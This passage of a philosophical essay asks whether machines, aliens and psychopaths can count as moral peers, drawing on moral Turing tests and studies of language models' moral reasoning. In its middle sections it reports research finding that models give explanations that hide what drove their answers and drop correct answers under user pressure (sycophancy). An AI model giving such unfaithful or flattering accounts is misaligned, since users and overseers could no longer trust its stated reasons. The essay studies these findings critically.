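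People also learned less from agreeing with an AI. Participants who agreed with its recommendation still expected more disagreement with it in future than they would with a human. On the calculation above, agreement should count in a machine's favour just as it does in a person's. But someone who initially suspects that the machine is guessing will need several good answers before trusting it. Myers and Everett suggest that participants thought a good answer from an AI was more likely to be a fluke. This could be prejudice or a sensible response to systems that make strange mistakes, and we can't tell which from the studies.

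A newer experiment suggests that trusting a machine is different from regarding it as a moral agent. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes how participants judged a warm chatbot and a competent one. When the stakes were low, they tended to see the warm chatbot as more trustworthy and more capable of moral emotions. When the stakes were high, they attributed more moral agency to the competent one, particularly if it recommended a utilitarian trade-off. So utilitarian advice, which made Myers and Everett's participants wary of an adviser, may in other circumstances make people more inclined to see the adviser as a moral agent.

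These experiments help to describe whom people treat as peers, but they can't show that people are right to do so. Skitka's participants kept their distance according to the strength of their own feelings, not the quality of the other person's judgement. Someone equally convinced of something false would presumably have sat just as far away, as many slave owners would have from an abolitionist. To justify their distance as a response to poor judgement, the participants would have needed the kind of independent evidence that Christensen asks for.

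We can also avoid people, or refuse their advice, while fully recognising them as moral peers. Most of us have a relative whose advice we would never take but to whom we would still feel we owed an explanation. Myers and Everett asked whether people would trust an adviser, not whether they would owe it an answer if it accused them of something.

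## Whether fluent moral talk shows moral understanding

We can't expect a being to answer an accusation it cannot understand. Talking with a newcomer about right and wrong is the obvious way to check whether it can understand one, but a good conversation is evidence of moral understanding only if beings without that understanding would usually converse badly.

Suppose we think a newcomer is as likely as not to understand moral reasons, and that 95% of beings who do understand them could discuss ethics intelligibly for an hour. If only 10% of those who don't understand could do the same, such a discussion raises the probability of understanding from 50% to about 90% (0.95/1.05). If 90% of them could, a discussion with an identical transcript raises it to only about 51% (0.95/1.85).

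So we need to know how the speaker could have learned to say such things without understanding them. If an alien who had never met a human objected to a punishment because the prisoner couldn't have known the law, we would rightly be impressed. The same objection from a language model is weaker evidence of moral understanding, because developers train such models on human writing, which contains many such objections. It is still some evidence, since children also learn to talk about fairness by listening to other people.

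### The moral Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser considered a moral version in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000). The judge discusses only morality, and the machine counts as a moral agent if judges can't identify it more often than chance. A Kantian and a utilitarian can agree on how often the judges guessed right, even though they would grade the machine's ethics differently.

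Allen, Varner and Zinser also described a version based on conduct. Judges read pairs of descriptions of real actions, one by a human and one by a machine, with every clue to identity removed. But judges might recognise the machine because it always behaved better than a person would. The three therefore suggested a "comparative" test, in which judges say whether one of the two is less moral, and the machine passes if they don't rate it below the human. This solves the problem but brings back the dispute the test was meant to avoid, because judges now need a standard of their own, and the grieving parents and Peter Singer would rate the talking car differently.

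Both tests are unfair to beings whose moral views differ from ours. A judge in the first version would quickly spot the aliens who condemn waking a sleeper, and they would lose the second version with any judge who thought robbery was worse. Yet these aliens blame, excuse and make amends much as we do. A fluent liar, meanwhile, could pass both tests. So at most, passing could be enough to show moral capacity, and failing would not show a lack of it. Bohn, in *The Moral Turing Test*, defends the test in roughly this way, as a sufficient test of whether an artificial intelligence acts morally.

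Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz, in *Against the moral Turing test* (2016), rejected any test based on imitation, even one about actions, because they thought it was open to deception and could let poor reasoning through. They preferred verification, which means designing a system so that people can inspect its reasoning and reliably predict its actions. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, also object that the test measures conversation, while they see morality as mainly about what one does.

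It makes sense for a hospital to verify how a robot reasons before buying it, but it is strange to require this of a prospective equal. None of us has verified how our colleagues reason, and an alien might fairly object to having its mind inspected if we did not offer the same access to ours.

### Psychopaths and inverted commas

Psychologists have run something like a moral Turing test on people. They ask whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but that hitting another child isn't. Psychologists call the rule against talking conventional and the rule against hitting moral.

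James Blair suspected that psychopaths would not distinguish moral rules, such as the rule against hitting, from conventional ones, such as the rule against talking in class. He thought that most people have a mechanism that checks their aggression when they see someone in distress, as a submissive posture checks an attack in some animals, and that children need this mechanism to learn which rules are moral. In a 1995 study, he compared ten psychopaths with ten other inmates. The psychopaths did fail to distinguish the two kinds of rule, but surprisingly, they tended to treat both as moral, saying that every act on the list was wrong even if the teacher allowed it. They also referred less often to the victim's welfare. Blair thought they judged everything wrong because they hoped for release and wanted to look reformed.

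Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove this incentive in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). They told 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy that exactly half of the listed acts would be wrong even without a rule against them, so nobody could make a good impression by condemning every act. Offenders' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they identified the wrong acts, but IQ and some individual components of psychopathy helped to predict it. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

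Levy thinks this conclusion came too quickly, because Blair asked the prisoners what they thought, while the later study in effect asked them to predict what normal people think. An anthropologist can make such predictions about a tribe whose morality she rejects. The later study also made the task easier by telling the offenders how many acts belonged in each group. Levy reports that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in their answers, and that those who scored higher on the emotional side of psychopathy did somewhat worse. Levy suspects that the offenders used their intelligence to follow other people's usage and had to rely on their own judgement when that failed.

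According to an old idea, an amoralist, who knows the moral rules but doesn't subscribe to them, may use moral words in inverted commas. When he says that an act is wrong, he means that other people call it "wrong", much as an atheist guide might tell tourists that a well is holy. Levy argues that if psychopaths talk this way, they don't believe the moral judgements they voice and so can't know them to be true, because knowing something requires believing it. He doesn't base this argument on their bad behaviour, since people often do what they believe to be wrong. He predicts that psychopaths would deny that certain rules bind them if they were asked the right questions and had nothing to gain by their answers.

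*Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that comes close to testing this. Online workers with different levels of psychopathy read moral dilemmas. Some said whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others said whether society would. If people high in psychopathy used moral words only in inverted commas, they should have predicted society's view as well as anyone and differed only in their own. They seemed to differ somewhat in both. The participants were not diagnosed offenders, but the result suggests that someone who doesn't feel bound by a rule may also be slightly worse at working out what the rule is.

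Other studies found that psychopathic traits affected answers to some moral questions but not others. According to *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, people with high psychopathy scores judged physical harm much as others did, but they judged threatening someone with injury to be no worse than a neutral act that frightened or hurt nobody. Questions about physical harm alone would not have revealed this difference. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked participants whether an action in a dilemma was acceptable and whether they would do it. Psychopathic traits affected only the answers about what participants would do.

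The task is a doubtful measure of morality. A post published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies points out that it can be immoral to drive on the right in a country whose authorities have chosen the left, even though they could change the rule. Levy notes that boxers waive the rule against punching. A stranger who gave unexpected answers might therefore have considered the questions more carefully than the examiner did.

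Still, the studies are useful to anyone who wants to interview a stranger. Questions with well-known answers are the easiest to answer by reporting what others call right or wrong, without sharing their judgment. An interviewer would do better to ask about less obvious wrongs, such as frightening someone without touching him, and to ask what the stranger would do as well as what it approves of.

### How well language models do

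Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) later gave a version of the moral Turing test to GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, they showed a representative sample of 299 American adults moral evaluations written by people and by the model. The participants first rated the passages without knowing who or what had written them, and they rated the model's higher on almost every dimension, including virtuousness, intelligence and trustworthiness. After learning that a computer had written some of the passages, they identified which ones at a rate better than chance.

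GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one, possibly because its answers were too good. Allen, Varner and Zinser had foreseen that a machine could fail the original test by outdoing us.

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a stronger human opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. They had the model answer 50 readers' dilemmas that Appiah had answered in the column. On average, 900 raters found the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

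These experiments settle whether a machine can sound like a good moral adviser, but not whether it can do what a good adviser does. This is partly because someone who writes to The Ethicist has already done some of the adviser's work by noticing a moral problem and selecting the facts that seem to bear on it. Most tests of language models likewise use scenarios in which the morally relevant facts are easy to see.

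Daniel Kilov and colleagues tested six leading models with and without this help in *Discerning What Matters* (2025), comparing them with ordinary people and professional philosophers. They graded how well each picked out the relevant features of a case, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a judgement and noticed missing information. On the usual vignettes, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. When the researchers buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people.

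*MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, also grades models' reasoning instead of their verdicts. It has 1,000 scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria written by experts, such as whether an answer mentions a particular person's interests or avoids harmful advice. Models' scores on mathematics and coding tests did not predict their scores on *MoReBench*.

Inconsistency is another sign that a fluent speaker lacks moral understanding. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could change with the wording of the question. Such a model might answer "no" when a nurse asks whether to report a colleague, and "no" again when she asks whether to keep quiet.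 It could give sensible reasons each time, and a judge who saw only one of the answers would have no reason to object.

These models are now old, and newer ones may well do better on all of these tests. But even a model with a perfect score might be producing the right moral answers by imitating moral reasoning without doing any, which Julia Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026). One way to test for this is with cases that resemble a familiar wrong but lack what makes it wrong. For example, a woman might take a wallet from a sleeping man's coat because he asked her to fetch it if he dozed off before the taxi came. A system that had learned only how people usually talk about taking wallets might condemn her.

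### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

When the car tells the parents that two deaths are fewer than three, they assume this is why it swerved. If it swerved for some other reason and composed the explanation afterwards, the parents could refute the explanation without changing what the car does next time. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer.

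Miles Turpin and colleagues gave an early demonstration of unfaithful explanations in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They showed models worked examples of multiple-choice questions, arranged so that the correct option was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions and to give plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. Other questions offered only weak evidence about which of two people had done something. The models often chose the person who fitted a social stereotype and justified the choice with whatever evidence pointed that way.

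Later models write out long reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can still omit what influenced the answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases in which the model changed its answer to match the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39% of the time. The questions were mostly factual, and both models have since been superseded. But there is no obvious reason why moral explanations should be more faithful than factual ones, and they are harder to check.

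People also give explanations that don't reflect how they reached their moral judgments. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 volunteers a survey on moral issues, using a trick clipboard that reversed the meaning of some statements after the volunteers had rated them. When asked to explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one altered statement as their own, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had just said. If unfaithful explanations disqualified a speaker from moral discussion, most people would be disqualified.

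Perhaps it matters more whether the reasons speakers give guide their later verdicts. If they don't, the speaker is only producing commentary. A judge may decide a case on a hunch and find the legal argument afterwards, but the published argument binds her in the next case, and lawyers can hold her to it. If the car still counts lives when its own passengers are in the majority, and gives up the policy when someone shows it a flaw in the argument, the parents are right to argue with the reasons it gives, whatever process made it swerve.

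### Is equivalent behaviour enough?

In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, the philosopher John Danaher defends a view he calls ethical behaviourism, which holds that if a robot consistently behaves roughly like a being we agree has significant moral status, we should give the robot the same status. Many people would object that moral status depends on what goes on inside. Critics made that objection in 2017, when Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a robot with a humanlike face, and one compared this to putting a smartphone in a dress.

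Danaher argues that we have to rely on behaviour to judge a being's moral status because, as Gunkel also points out, nobody can observe another being's consciousness directly. This is a claim about evidence, and Danaher doesn't deny that inner states exist or that they are what ultimately gives a being its status. On this view, if we met a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that acts exactly as a person does but has no experiences, we would have no grounds for treating it differently from a person. The view doesn't imply that Sophia's citizenship made sense, because Sophia could not hold much of a conversation.

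Danaher is writing about what we owe to robots, but we can extend his argument to whether they understand morality. If anything, it seems more plausible for understanding than for pain. We can imagine a being that winces and cries out but feels nothing. It is harder to imagine one that applied moral reasons correctly to every new case, corrected its mistakes and kept its promises even when that was against its interests, but didn't understand those reasons.

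Danaher requires consistent behaviour, which is much more than good conversation. A psychopath may seem just like his neighbour in an interview but behave very differently in a marriage. Danaher also counts every observable pattern as behaviour, including brain activity. Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)* reports that psychopathic people show distinctive brain activity when processing moral matters, so Danaher could count this as a behavioural difference even in a psychopath whose answers were perfect. We would still need to know which internal differences matter, since an alien with no brain would differ from us in all of them. The post also reports that prolonged, intensive treatment can reduce psychopathic behaviour, so unusual processing doesn't determine how someone will act.

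The comparison with other people also has a weakness. When my neighbour tells me she feels guilty, I also rely on knowing that she learned those words as I did and has the same kind of brain. If I discovered she had been reading from a script, I would stop inferring guilt from her words, although her behaviour hadn't changed. Imitation of human writing is a rival explanation for a language model's moral talk, and we already know it is partly true. It becomes less convincing as the model's behaviour departs further from anything in that writing.

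*Meta-ethics and AI* offers a more detailed functional standard. To have an ethics of its own, an AI system would need to work out what principles it should follow (moral reasoning), aim to do what those principles require (moral intentionality), and revise them when it finds them inconsistent (moral reflection). It would not need consciousness for this, though the paper leaves open whether full moral agency and responsibility require it.

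The paper relies mainly on an analogy with board games. When the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers attributed its success to massive calculation and rules that people had supplied. When AlphaGo began to beat the best Go players, professionals studied its moves and changed how they played. Many people said that it understood the game more deeply than they did, even though it chose whichever move gave it the best chance of winning.

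The same paper holds that current language models do not reason morally, since they produce moral sentences by predicting the next piece of text. This is hard to reconcile with the AlphaGo analogy. If AlphaGo can have insight into Go although all it does is maximise its chance of winning, we can't rule out moral reasoning in a language model just by describing its mechanism. The paper's better argument is that such models can't derive for themselves the principles they should live by, but on a functional standard, we would have to test them to find out. Rini's point about Go is also a problem for the analogy, since ethics has no agreed winner to show whether a machine's strange move was a good one.

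### Gaita and the speaker's life

The philosopher Raimond Gaita suggests a different reason for doubt, that in ethics it matters who is speaking. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) applies this idea to machines through a story about Adam, whose father, a utilitarian philosopher, is in a coma. With aggressive treatment, the father would probably live another ten years in poorer health. Without it, he would probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam doesn't know what to do, so he consults a phone app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it recommends, and sleeps soundly.

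Sparrow expects us to think that Adam is shallow. Yet nobody would call a man shallow for using an app to calculate his mortgage payments, or for following a good mechanic's advice about his car. Anyone with the right skill can solve those problems for someone else. But Adam's problem is his own, and if he later feels remorse, it will be about what he did, not about the app's reasoning.

Sparrow thinks people are often right to ask for moral advice. But he thinks the most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced a similar decision, and that its weight depends on how that person has lived. The same sentence may be profound when a wise person says it and banal when printed on a tea towel. Some speakers, in Gaita's phrase, "stand behind" their words. Sparrow argues that machines can't do this, and so can advise us only as a book can. They have no lives that could show what they understand,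 and no faces or voices in which we could tell sincerity from pretence. He adds that we can't make sense of a machine whose life was blighted by guilt or transformed by forgiveness.

Much of this is true of advice. A widow's remarks about grief carry more weight than a clever teenager's, even if the teenager says the same thing. But Sparrow's argument seems to prove less than he wants. An anonymous letter can move us even if we know nothing about the writer's life and never see their face. People who are almost completely paralysed and communicate by blinking can certainly stand behind their words. Sparrow could reply that these people had expressive lives before they were paralysed, or that we understand them through other people who have such lives. It would be harder to say this of an alien with a long and difficult history and a body we couldn't read at all.

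Moral authority is also different from moral standing. A child who knows little about life can still say "You promised", and an adult who broke the promise owes the child an answer. The First Robot Existentialist would be in the same position when it asked why we made it the way we did. It would not need wisdom to ask, and pointing out that it had no face would not answer its question.

Gaita's idea matters more when the newcomer is the one who has done wrong. We want an apology to come from someone who will remember it tomorrow and stand by it. But that takes only the memory and stable commitments that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar require of any person, which an engineer might be able to supply. Sparrow struggles to imagine a machine that could feel remorse. He suspects that if one ever lived alongside us, with a face and a life of its own, it would be unclear whether it was still a machine.

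### Evidence beyond talk

Discussion can still be a good test if we ask about more than one case and vary the questions. The simplest variations are to reword a question without changing its substance, or to swap the parties so that the speaker's own side loses. We can also change the fact that the speaker's stated reason depends on. The oath-keeper says she stayed on the bank because of her oath, so we could ask what she would have done if the people she swore it to had released her that morning. If she would still have let the child drown, the oath was at most part of her reason.

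We would learn more from how the speaker responds to criticism. A speaker who always gives way isn't taking criticism in, and one who never changes her mind may not be either. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that AI assistants often abandoned correct answers when a user merely expressed doubt. A fair test would therefore mix good objections with empty but equally confident ones, and check whether the speaker could tell them apart. The examiner needn't agree with the speaker's final verdict, but he does have to judge which objections are good, and an alien might reasonably dispute his judgment.

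Conduct is harder to fake than talk, particularly when it requires sacrifice and the agent doesn't know that anyone is watching. But it is also easy to misread. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). About 60% of the ethicists thought it was bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten some at their last evening meal, not clearly fewer than the 45% of non-philosophers. It would be rash to conclude that the ethicists didn't understand their own arguments, because they may have eaten meat simply out of hunger, and some of them were probably a little ashamed of it.

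So we learn less from a single lapse than from what happens after someone points it out. A person who understood the complaint may make excuses or get angry, but she will usually recognise that she has something to answer for, and over the years the complaint should make some difference to what she does. We could look for the same signs in an alien or a machine if it lasted long enough for us to see whether its behaviour changed.

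## Who decides what is intelligible

In March 2016 Google's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, the leading human player. Move 37 of the second game stunned the expert commentators, and some thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won that game and three of the other four. Rini uses this story to introduce her example of machines that protect sofas as carefully as we protect babies. If we asked these machines why, their answer might make as little sense to us as AlphaGo's explanation of Move 37 would have, if it could have given one.

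The machines fail Rini's rule on this point because they can't offer a reason that we find intelligible. But whether we can understand their reason for protecting a sofa depends on our minds as well as theirs. A more intelligent listener might understand it immediately, and it would be strange if a being lost its standing as a moral peer because those around it weren't intelligent enough to understand its reasons.

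It is also unclear whether the rule applies to each decision or to the being that makes it. The machines can presumably explain why they rescue babies and don't kick dogs, so we can understand their views on nearly everything except sofas. If one inexplicable commitment disqualified a being, few humans would qualify either. It seems more sensible to ask whether a being can give and follow moral reasons in general, and to treat sofas as a subject on which the machines haven't yet explained themselves. We would still need to decide how to interpret that failure.

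### Why morality has no equivalent of winning

Players could tell that AlphaGo's Move 37 was good without understanding it, and could look for its purpose afterwards. One win could have been luck, but AlphaGo kept winning, and the rules of Go make it clear who has won.

Suppose a house is on fire, and one of Rini's machines carries out two sofas before it goes back for the baby, who dies. It is hard to think of any later event that would show the machine had been right. If we counted the survivors, the machine could object that we should have counted the sofas too. People might come to approve of what it did, but their approval would be no evidence if the machine had worn them down or altered them. Every test we might propose already contains a moral standard, which the machine could dispute. Rini allows that protecting sofas might really matter "from the point of view of the universe", and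 that the machines might know this but be unable to explain it to our limited brains. They might also have gone badly wrong, and she thinks we couldn't tell which.

This is a little too pessimistic, because we can check some moral demands against something like a score. In 1847 the physician Ignaz Semmelweis told the doctors on his maternity ward in Vienna to wash their hands in chlorinated lime before examining women in labour. No accepted theory explained why this would help, and some doctors found the demand insulting. The death rate on the ward fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June. Everyone agreed that the mothers ought to live, so the results could vindicate a demand that made little sense at the time.

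A machine could earn our trust in the same way if its odd verdicts depended on factual claims we could check. If it protected sofas on the grounds that damaged ones gave off a poison, we could test the air. But Rini's machines seem to value sofas for their own sake, and no measurement could show whether they are right to. We therefore have no good reason to defer to them about sofas, or to let them run the fire brigade. They may still be our equals, since we often refuse to defer to people who are.

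### Minds that may be beyond us

The obvious objection to Rini's rule is that it is parochial. We might not understand a morality that suited another kind of creature, or one that was better than ours, and we would then reject it because of our own limits.

The philosopher David Roden has taken this possibility further than most. In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), he calls a being posthuman if it descends by some technical process from the human world of people, tools and institutions and can function outside that world. Present AI systems don't qualify, because people have to build, maintain and power them. Posthumans might be much cleverer than us, but Roden is more interested in stranger differences. He imagines beings that share thoughts directly, in a rich nonverbal medium, until they have no use for language. They might then lose the ability to think anything we could put in a sentence,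 such as that snow is white. Others might have experiences that don't belong to any continuing self. Such a being might not think of itself as having a life that could go well or badly, and Rawls's idea of forming and revising a conception of a good life would not apply to it.

Roden thinks our technology might produce such beings, so we ought to work out whether that would be good or bad. But he also thinks we might be unable to assess their lives fairly if they differed from us as much as we differ from other primates.

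Roden does not conclude that posthumans would be unintelligible in principle. He argues that if they were, an inability to understand them would have to be part of the essence of being human, and he doesn't believe in human essences. This argument seems too quick. We can say that dogs will never follow a proof in geometry without supposing that dogs have an essence. Roden's better point is that the technology that produced posthumans might also produce go-betweens who could think both in our way and in theirs. Somebody could then understand the posthumans, though perhaps nobody much like us. Roden later wrote in *Dark Posthumanism* (2016) that there are reasons to allow that posthumans could be "effectively uninterpretable". The two claims are compatible, because something can be intelligible in principle but impossible to understand in practice.

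Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the limit*, also rejects accounts of agency that rest on human experience or social practice. That seems fair, since such an account would rule out by definition any agent too unlike us. But a moral peer, unlike a mere agent, must also make claims on others and answer theirs. If a being had no beliefs we could express, no self and no use for claims, it would be odd to say that we had wrongly refused to treat it as a peer, because that relation would not be possible between us. The complaint of parochialism is therefore most serious about beings that do make claims but have reasons for them that we can't follow.

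We might also make the opposite mistake and think machines are easier to understand than they are. Dorobantu (2024), in *A for Artificial, but Also Alien*, assumes for the sake of argument that a machine is conscious, and asks what virtues it would have. By one estimate it might think ten thousand times faster than we do, so watching us would be like watching a garden grow. It would seem very patient, but it might never feel the urge to hurry that a patient nurse has to resist. It might also respond tactfully to the feelings of thousands of people at once without ever having been hurt itself. Dorobantu finds this eerie, and even deceitful.

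So a judge who relied on first impressions would turn away the sofa-guards, who might have a good reason, and welcome a machine that seemed kind but had motives nothing like what we mean by kindness. If that can happen, we need to know that we have understood a being correctly, not only that it makes sense to us, before we recognize it as a moral peer.

Dorobantu may exaggerate how much is missing, though. He thinks that patience without inner resistance is hardly a virtue. Aristotle, whose division of the virtues he borrows, thought that a temperate person has no bad appetites to resist, and ranked this above resisting them successfully. Humans already disagree about whether virtue requires a struggle, so a machine that never struggled would raise a familiar question. Dorobantu himself finds one machine virtue fairly easy to relate to, as would the oath-keeper who let the child drown. It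 is honouring an old commitment that no longer makes sense given the machine's own improved understanding.

### Williams on the human standpoint

The complaint of parochialism seems to assume a higher standpoint, from which someone could see that ours is too narrow. Bernard Williams's essay *The Human Prejudice*, published after his death in 2003, denies that such a standpoint exists. People used to believe that human beings mattered to the universe, either as its finest creatures or its most wretched. Some who have given up this belief feel that our lives fail a test of cosmic importance. Williams replies that there is no such test. Human beings are important to us, and we can say so without claiming that they are important in an absolute sense.

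Critics call this speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams thinks the two work differently. When racists had to justify themselves, they produced false claims about intelligence or character. But when we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help just because they are human, and there seems to be no further reason behind it. Oppressed people have also been able to speak for themselves, while no other animal on earth can ask for a justification or understand one. The only moral question about animals is therefore how we should treat them, whereas a man who thought the only moral question about women was how men should treat them would already be prejudiced.

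Williams then imagines that intelligent aliens arrive who have their own rules and can answer back. He says that anyone who thought the only question was how to treat them would have "seriously underestimated the problem". So although he defends a human standpoint, he doesn't use it to shut out strangers who can argue with us.

The aliens in Williams's main example are benevolent and very good at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble, and they offer to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our other peculiarities. Some humans want to accept and others want to resist. Williams points out that even those who want to accept have to use arguments that other humans can recognise. The aliens might share these arguments. But principles that any rational being could accept might not tell two very different species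 how to live together, and the two might manage no more than a promise not to attack each other. The aliens might even conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Anyone who has renounced all loyalty to the species may then have no way to be sure that wanting to survive isn't one more selfish prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is whose side you are on.

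Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams and quotes his critics. Peter Singer answers Williams's question: "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thinks we should reject the instinct to stand by our tribe if a fair and far-sighted judge found that removing us was the only way to avoid much greater misery and injustice. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu argues that species membership is arbitrary, because we probably wouldn't mind discovering that half of humanity was made of silicon instead of carbon. Grau replies that this shows only that the biologist's classification doesn't matter to us, since our everyday idea of a human being would include the silicon half. Savulescu also says that self-interest could justify resisting the aliens, but Grau fairly objects that Williams was asking for a moral justification.

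Singer is right that loyalty can't show who is correct, but his answer helps only if we can find out what is right. If the aliens gave an argument for our removal that we could follow, we could look for mistakes in it. If they gave us the moral equivalent of Move 37, we would have to agree to die on trust, without having seen a win that showed their judgment was good. So even Singer's position seems to need reasons that humans can understand, at least before we act.

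Williams's argument justifies resisting the aliens, but it doesn't show that they aren't our moral peers, since someone can resist an equal. The resisters could argue with the aliens, keep agreements with them and accuse them of injustice, and in doing so would treat them as moral peers. The aliens might also understand the resistance easily. Williams observes that humans are the only creatures on earth that could be moved by loyalty to their own species as a reason they can reflect on and put into words. The aliens presumably could be too, unless they had trained themselves out of it. And although we can judge only with the concepts we have, we can acquire more.

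### Human sacrifice at Valladolid

In 1550 and 1551, on the orders of the emperor Charles V, a panel of theologians and lawyers met in the Spanish city of Valladolid to consider whether Spain could justly subdue the peoples of the Americas by war before preaching to them. The scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda said it could. According to History Today's *The Valladolid Debate on the Rights of Indigenous People*, he said these peoples were as inferior to the Spaniards "as children to adults, women to men". The Dominican friar Bartolomé de las Casas, who had been a bishop in Mexico, said the wars were a crime.

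The two men argued largely on paper. In *Contained Herein Is a Debate or Disputation*, Glanville, Lupher and Feile Tomes (2023) translate the documents that Las Casas had printed in Seville in 1552. They explain that Sepúlveda hadn't heard Las Casas speak. He read a summary of the speech, picked out twelve objections and answered them. Las Casas then wrote a reply to each answer, usually a much longer one.

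Human sacrifice was Sepúlveda's most effective example. He held that Spain could punish it as an offence against natural law, the moral law that all people were supposed to know by reason alone. He also claimed that more than 20,000 people a year had been sacrificed in New Spain, roughly modern Mexico, so thirty years of Spanish rule had saved 600,000. Las Casas answered that the number was fewer than fifty a year, or the Spaniards would never have found the country so full of people. He added that the Spaniards had sacrificed more people to their "beloved goddess Greed" in any single year than the Indigenous peoples had offered to their gods in a century.

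Las Casas didn't rest his case on the numbers. He also argued that the practice had reasons behind it. First Things' *In Defense of Human Sacrifice* sets out the steps:

1. Natural law obliges people to honour God and to offer him the best things they have.
2. Nothing in nature is more valuable than human life.
3. So, as far as natural reason can tell, people should offer human lives to God.

Christians knew from revelation that the conclusion was false, but Las Casas doubted that anyone could prove it false without revelation. In the replies that Glanville and colleagues translate, he reminds his learned audience that their intellectual ancestors had reasoned the same way. The Romans, terrified of Hannibal, had sacrificed two Gauls and two Greeks in the cattle market to appease their gods. Julius Caesar reported that the Gauls thought only a human life could pay for a human life. People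 in Spain had also practiced human sacrifice.

Las Casas also argued that a mistaken conscience still binds the person who has it. If people sincerely believe that their idols are the true God, they must defend them, if necessary with their lives, just as Christians must defend their own faith. He believed that they would go to hell whether or not they defended their gods. But he thought they were in "probable error", which in the language of his time meant an error supported by respectable arguments and authorities, and that no human court could justly punish them for it. In his view, they couldn't be expected to change their minds even after a Christian had corrected them several times, and they would never have to believe a preacher who arrived with killers and thieves.

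This comes very close to Rini's condition. Las Casas found the conclusion abhorrent and still showed his listeners how someone could reach it from a premise they accepted. The episode also shows that claims about what "humans" or "Europeans" can understand are unreliable. Both men were learned Catholics who could quote the same ancient authors, yet one saw a crime that justified conquest and the other saw an intelligible mistake. Whether something is judged intelligible depends largely on which listener we ask, how hard he has tried to understand it, and whether he or his friends would profit if he failed.

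However, Las Casas may have made these people intelligible partly by making them sound like his colleagues. The reason he offered for sacrifice, giving God the best, was a European one built from Aquinas and Roman history. Accounts that Nahuatl-speaking people gave after the conquest have a different emphasis. In them, one god leapt into a fire and became the sun, the other gods gave up their lives to set it moving, and a common word for sacrifice meant the payment of a debt. These ideas overlap with Las Casas's reason but aren't the same. No Indigenous person addressed the panel, so nobody who had held the belief could correct the version the judges heard.

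The priest's intelligible reason does not help the person on the altar. Las Casas wanted the sacrifices to stop, but he opposed the war because he thought preaching would end them, and because an invading army would kill far more innocent people than the priests did.

### Claims that listeners have no words for

Las Casas could use ideas his listeners already had, but sometimes the idea a speaker needs doesn't exist yet. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes the case of Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University in the early 1970s. A professor there kept groping her. She developed physical symptoms from the stress, asked for a transfer, didn't get one, and left. When she applied for unemployment benefit, the form asked why she had given up her job. She didn't know what to call what the professor had done, so she wrote that her reasons were personal,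 and the office turned her down. In 1975 a group of women who had met to discuss such experiences decided to call them "sexual harassment".

Fricker calls what happened to Wood a hermeneutical injustice. Someone suffers it when a gap in her society's shared ideas prevents her from explaining an important experience to others, or even understanding it herself, and the gap exists because people like her had too little part in forming those ideas. Wood had an excellent reason for leaving, but to the official who read the form, it would have looked like a whim.

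Gaile Pohlhaus (2012) pointed out that the speakers often do have the words, and that more powerful people decline to learn them. This is closer to the case of the sofa-guards, who may understand one another. Fricker's remedy is a habit of listening. If someone struggles to explain herself, we should consider that we may lack an idea she needs before deciding that she is talking nonsense.

Not every baffling claim is sound. Wood's turned out to be, but plenty of people have insisted on things that no new concept ever showed to be sound. Fricker also separates injustice from bad luck. A patient whose illness medicine hasn't yet identified may be unable to make sense of his own behaviour, even if nobody has wronged him. The sofa-guards would be in a similar position at first, because they would be new and nobody would have had time to learn from them. Their position would become unjust if we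 then made it impossible to learn from them, for instance by training them to stop mentioning sofas because the subject annoyed customers.

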